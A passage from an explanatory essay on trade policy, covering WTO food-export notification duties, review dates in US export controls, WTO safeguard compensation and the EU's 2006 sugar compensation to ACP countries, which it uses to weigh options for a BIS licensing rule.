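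WTO members have a duty of this kind for food. Before restricting food exports, a government must consider the effects on importing countries' food security, give notice, and consult those countries if they ask. Most developing countries are exempt. During the food crisis of 2007 and 2008, dozens of governments restricted exports, but few gave notice.

Review dates have a longer history in export control. Under the US Export Administration Act of 1979, controls adopted for foreign-policy reasons expired after a year unless the government extended them, which it routinely did. The act also required the government to consider how other countries would react, but mainly whether their reaction would defeat the controls. Congress replaced the act in 2018, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still put dates in its rules. In November 2025 it suspended a rule on companies owned by blacklisted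 firms for a year, and it later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The November 2026 rule could include a review date and require BIS, before keeping the licence requirement, to publish how long Malaysian hospitals had waited for licences.

The WTO's rules on safeguards, which are temporary barriers against a surge of imports, combine a review date with compensation. A government must consult the exporting countries and try to agree on compensation, usually lower tariffs on something else. If they can't agree, the exporters may eventually retaliate. Barriers planned to last more than three years need a review halfway through, and rich countries must remove them within eight years. Large exporters can get better offers than small ones because their retaliation would do more damage.

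The EU has also paid cash compensation. In 2006 it decided to cut its guaranteed sugar price by 36%, which hurt 18 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that sold sugar to Europe at the old price. It set aside about 1.25 billion euros to help them modernise their sugar industries or move into other work. Those countries had a long-standing sugar agreement with the EU, and officials knew how much each had sold. Nobody has comparable records for millions of people who each pay a few dollars more for a phone, so a government would find it easier to change the policy than to compensate them.
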